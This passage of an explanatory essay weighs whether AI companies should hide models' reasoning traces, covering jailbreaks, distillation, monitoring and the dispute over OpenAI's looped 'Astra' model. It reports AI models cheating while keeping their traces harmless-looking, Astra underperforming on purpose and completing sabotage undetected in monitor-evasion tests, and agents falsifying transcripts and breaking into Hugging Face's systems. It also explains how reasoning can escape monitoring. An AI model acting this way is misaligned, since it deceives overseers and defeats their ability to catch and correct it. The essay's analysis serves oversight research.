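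OpenAI hid the trace from the start, when it introduced its o1 model in September 2024. In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace for signs of misbehaviour, such as manipulating the user. It admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by showing a model-written summary and training o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answers. Developers who built on o1 still paid for the hidden text, which the programmer Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

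The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, showed R1's full reasoning trace in January 2025 and let anyone download the model. A month later, Anthropic also made the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible, explaining in *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) that this would make answers easier to understand and check. But Anthropic had reservations and called the display a research preview. In rare cases, it withheld passages on topics such as dangerous weapons and told users when it had done so.

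The preview didn't last. Later in 2025 Anthropic began to show summaries of its newer models' reasoning, and Google did the same with Gemini.

By late 2026 users could see even less. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, states that no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but newer Claude models return no reasoning text by default. Customers pay for the full reasoning either way. Some models may also refuse to reveal their internal reasoning in the answer when asked. If the bookkeeper uses an app built on Claude, she sees a summary only if the app's developer has switched it on.

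### Whether visible reasoning helps jailbreakers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. When Anthropic showed Claude's reasoning, it warned that malicious people might use it to plan better jailbreaks, and it now cites preventing misuse as a reason for summarizing it. OpenAI didn't mention jailbreaks when it explained why it hid o1's reasoning. Neither announcement included a measurement of how much visible reasoning helps an attacker.

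Open-weight models make the risk look smaller, since anyone can already read the traces of R1 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in private. Someone who wants ordinary harmful text therefore has little need to attack a closed model. Hiding the trace matters more for abilities that only closed models have. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. With a model like that, even slight help to attackers could do serious harm.

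But this justifies hiding only some traces, not the one behind the bookkeeper's question about a job. Anthropic's approach in early 2025, which withheld harmful passages and showed the rest, fits the risk better than hiding everything. However, it depends on software to detect those passages, and the software will sometimes miss one.

Honest researchers lose a lot when companies hide all of a model's reasoning. Much of the independent evidence on whether traces are faithful, including Young's study and the one by Gema and colleagues, comes from models whose traces anyone can read. Outsiders can't run the same tests on the raw reasoning of the most widely used chatbots. Companies can fix a weakness that a researcher reports, but one that an attacker finds first may stay secret for months, so it is far from clear that openness helps attackers more than honest researchers.

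Companies also have defences other than secrecy. OpenAI reports that new training and testing made Astra much more resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI hides the raw traces of both models, so this doesn't show that Astra would be equally safe if users could see its reasoning.

### Copying by rivals

There is better evidence for the danger of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. A rival can send a model many questions and train its own "student" model on the replies. The student learns more when the replies include reasoning traces, because these show the steps as well as the result.

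*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, student models that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries. Rivals evidently think the traces are worth having. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an organised attempt, which had begun by early July 2026, to extract what the company calls protected reasoning.

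Users have no reason to accept secrecy just because a company wants to stay ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* therefore also presents copying as a safety issue, arguing that a copy may reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same argument in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The think tank CNAS (2026) adds a national security argument. It points out that China's security services already use models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers for surveillance and military modernisation, and warns that more capable copies would make cyberattacks worse.

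The safety argument is sound but limited, and the companies making it profit from secrecy. Hiding reasoning traces makes copying slower and more expensive, but rivals can still train on final answers, which no company can hide from its customers.

A policy of hiding the reasoning trace may also fail to keep it hidden. In an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra. The policy was therefore withholding the trace from honest users while determined copiers could often get it. A few months later, the success rate for this kind of extraction had fallen to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

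Free open-weight models weaken the argument about copying less than the one about jailbreaks. A rival can already train on R1's traces, but it gains most from the traces of a model more capable than its own.

The number of traces also matters. The bookkeeper might open ten in a month, while a copier with 2,000 accounts that each ask 50 questions a day would collect 3 million in 30 days. A limit of 20 raw traces a day for each account would never affect her, but the copier would need 5,000 accounts to collect as many, which would make the campaign easier to notice. O’Shei objects to the secrecy on behalf of heavier users, who pay for the reasoning and rely on it to see when an automated process is going wrong. A daily limit wouldn't satisfy them, but a company could give them more traces after checking who they are.

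### Unedited text that upsets or misleads

OpenAI did not want to show users an "unaligned chain of thought", meaning one that doesn't follow the company's rules for what the model should say. Anthropic warned that Claude's reasoning trace would contain incorrect, misleading and half-baked thoughts, and that it would sound colder than Claude's answers because the company had not trained Claude's usual character into it.

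The bookkeeper could easily come across one. The model might consider whether she is exaggerating her mother's illness to avoid a difficult decision, and then drop the idea. That would be unpleasant to read, and she might wrongly think the suspicion had affected the advice. A warning that the trace is a rough draft wouldn't fully solve this, because people in Levy and colleagues' experiment did little better than chance when they tried to find the influential sentence.

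Still, discomfort is a weak reason to keep the text from adults who ask for it. A company can keep the trace closed until the user opens it. In the exam experiment, people who saw raw traces accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw none, which is some reassurance that traces don't mislead users. Traces are also useful partly because they include the half-baked thoughts. If the model guesses a rent of €700 and never checks it, the bookkeeper would want to see the guess.

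### Reasoning written for an audience

OpenAI's most interesting argument is that hiding the trace keeps it a truthful record of the model's reasoning. Companies train reasoning models by rewarding good results. If nobody scores the trace itself, training doesn't directly reward the model for leaving bad plans out of it, so safety staff can look for them there. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, reports that monitoring traces could catch cheating far more effectively than monitoring only actions and outputs, and that even a weaker model could do the monitoring.

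Showing customers the trace tempts the company to make it more appealing. Suppose a chatbot recommends the move because the bookkeeper seems to want to leave town. Users rate a trace that includes this reason 2 out of 5, but give a 4 to one that makes the same recommendation and mentions only salary and rent. If the company trains on these ratings, the model will produce more traces of the second kind, while its reason for recommending the move may stay the same. Baker and colleagues' models similarly kept cheating once their traces looked harmless.

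In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company designed o1 to hide the trace mainly to protect it from such pressure in the long term, and secondarily to prevent distillation. The 2024 announcement gave both monitoring and competitive advantage as reasons without ranking them, so outsiders have to take his ranking on trust. But the announcement did say that the company couldn't train user preferences into the trace if it wanted to monitor it, so Pachocki didn't invent that reason afterwards.

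The argument is weak where it assumes that showing traces leads to training on them, since a company can show a trace and leave it out of training. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it did not apply its usual character training to the trace. Commercial pressure makes this harder to sustain, because every embarrassing trace that a user posts online gives the company a reason to clean up later ones. A public commitment not to train on traces, which an outside evaluator could check, would address this problem more directly than hiding them.

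Anthropic raised another possibility, which it called much more speculative. A model that learns in training that its thoughts will be shown to others might start to hide some of them, even if nobody rewards it for doing so. There is now some evidence that an audience can affect what a model writes in its trace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in one evaluation, merely telling Astra that a monitor would read its trace could make it shorten the trace disproportionately. But that was a safety monitor, which a company needs if it wants to catch bad plans, and hiding traces from customers doesn't remove it.

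Two years of hiding hasn't kept OpenAI's traces reliable, either. Pachocki writes that the company's ability to rely on them is "progressively diminishing", for these reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.
- They are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning.
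- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

None of these pressures involves customers reading traces. Hiding the traces may still have helped, because they might have deteriorated faster if OpenAI had published them. But a company that hides its traces mainly to protect monitoring has to show that publishing them would add much to the existing pressures.

### Summaries, delay and vetted access

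Summaries are the usual compromise between showing every raw trace and showing nothing. In the exam experiment, they kept about 60% of the raw trace's improvement in correct judgments, though chance could account for much of that difference. They also reduce what a copier can learn. But users can't check what the summarizing model left out. Traces in Young's study mentioned the planted hint three times as often as final answers did, and a summary that kept only the arguments for the answer would lose much of that advantage.

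Companies could instead publish samples of raw traces after a delay. Year-old traces would be less useful to a rival trying to catch up, but researchers could still use them to study how often traces omit what mattered. They wouldn't help the bookkeeper, who has to answer her new employer this month. The delay would matter less in a legal dispute, where a court might not hear the case until two years after the model gave its advice.

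With vetted access, a company shows the raw traces to selected outsiders. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues that external auditors, as well as users, need to be able to interpret a model after its release. The fullest example so far followed a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026).

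The investigators couldn't question the main model involved. METR also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, and it couldn't rule out better forgeries it had missed. Even so, the investigators learned far more than they could have from summaries.

Vetted access could help ordinary users indirectly. The bookkeeper can't find out how often her chatbot's traces leave out an influence that mattered, but an evaluator with access to raw traces could measure the rate and publish it. For her to know how much she can infer from a summary, the evaluator would also have to test summaries, because they can omit influences that the trace reports.

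A company that picks its own evaluators can turn away critical ones. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* treats the matter as a fundamental decision about who can interpret a system. Vetted access leaves that decision with the company unless a law or regulator takes it over.

### The dispute over Astra

All these compromises depend on the model producing a trace worth reading. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking.

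Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains the technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. An ordinary language model passes information once through all its layers to produce the next piece of text. To reason at length, it has to write text and read it back. A looped model sends information through some of its layers several times before it writes anything. For example, an ordinary model with 80 layers can take 80 steps in a row between one word and the next. If a looped model runs 20 of those layers five times and the other 60 once, it can take 160 steps, and the extra steps leave no text behind.

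Studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Reasoning that never becomes text is also harder for rivals to copy. Companies therefore have two commercial reasons to make reasoning less readable, whatever they think about safety.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the model could solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". Several experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

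OpenAI disputed the report. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited its use of the technique so that the model's reasoning would stay legible, and Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra does write out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company didn't intend this.

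OpenAI doesn't dispute that Astra is harder to monitor. In its safety overview, published on release day, it says the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its own reasoning trace and less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

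The company also explains why it released the model anyway. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is a real improvement, but the count relies partly on the ability to notice misbehaviour, which has declined. The fall in flags would be more convincing if Astra's traces were as readable as its predecessor's. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

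The dispute is mainly about why monitoring would become harder. Pachocki expects this to happen "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", while the critics fear that looped designs will speed up the decline. Both could be right. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists four threats to readable traces: a shift to reasoning outside text, drift away from legible English, direct pressure from training, and indirect pressure from training. It says traces are readable partly because the ordinary design forces models to write out their reasoning when a task is difficult. A looped design relaxes that requirement, and so does any improvement that lets a model solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning.

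### Who gets to know how readable a model is

About forty researchers from several companies and institutes, including Pachocki, had endorsed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper that described readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. It asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the EU's code of practice has developers file this information with the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The regulator can then see when models become harder to monitor, but a user choosing between chatbots may never find out.

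Researchers have begun to work out what such a report could contain. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposed a set of tests and a score for how well a trace reveals misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends also publishing the "opaque serial depth" of a company's most advanced models, including those it uses only internally. This is roughly the number of steps a model can take in a row without producing anything readable. In the example above, it is 80 for the ordinary model and 160 for the looped one.

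Under the proposal, an outside evaluator could check the figure without revealing the design. It could interview employees, who could also report false figures to it. Greater depth only makes hidden reasoning possible, so tests would still be needed to show whether a model uses it. Outside experts would see the companies' unredacted test results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, with trade secrets removed, perhaps every six months. Companies would give up some secrecy about their designs, but much less than if they published traces.

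In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that people must not lose the ability to scrutinise AI as it becomes more capable, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They were writing after a summer in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all acted against outside organisations.

The Hugging Face incident supports them. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened. A record of actions can show that an agent broke into a system, but it is much less useful for determining whether the agent knew it had left its assigned task, which matters when deciding how to prevent a repeat. Readable traces can also show what a company could have known. Henry quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more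 than a day before the breach.

Accountability doesn't always require insight into a model's reasoning. A court can hold an AI company responsible for damage its agents caused without establishing what the agents intended, just as it can hold a carmaker responsible for faulty brakes. Readable reasoning also can't serve as evidence if nobody keeps it. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep.

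For users, this argument supports a duty to preserve traces more than a right to see them in the chat window. If a chatbot's false statement about a pension cost the bookkeeper her savings, her lawyer would want the raw trace, because the summary might have left out the mistake. A judge could examine the trace privately, as the EU's highest court allows with trade secrets in credit scoring. But the trace wouldn't show the mistake if the model made it in steps that never became text.

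### What a user can still probe

As models write down less of their reasoning, reading the trace becomes a weaker check, even if the company shows all of it. METR found traces most informative when a model had to write in order to do the task. If the chatbot can add up two years of rent and moving costs without writing out the steps, the trace may contain no sum for the bookkeeper to check. A short trace could mean that the question was easy or that the model did most of the work without writing it down, and a fluent summary of the trace would look much the same in both cases.

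She can still ask the chatbot to include the calculation in its answer. The chatbot may have reached its recommendation some other way, so the calculation isn't evidence of how it reasoned, but she can check whether the rent is right. Links to sources and lists of assumptions are still useful because she can check those too.

Users can test what influenced a model's advice by changing the input and comparing the answers. This is the only test that works just as well however little the model writes, but users have to suspect an influence before they can test for it.

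Readings of a model's activations could suggest what to suspect, and they don't depend on the model writing anything. Pachocki sees great value in combining them with trace monitoring. Henry likewise argues that investigators should be able to look inside a model, not only at what it wrote, though he notes that Google DeepMind's researchers consider most current techniques inadequate for large models doing long, complex tasks. The bookkeeper would also depend on the company to take these readings, whereas she can check a trace for a wrong rent herself.
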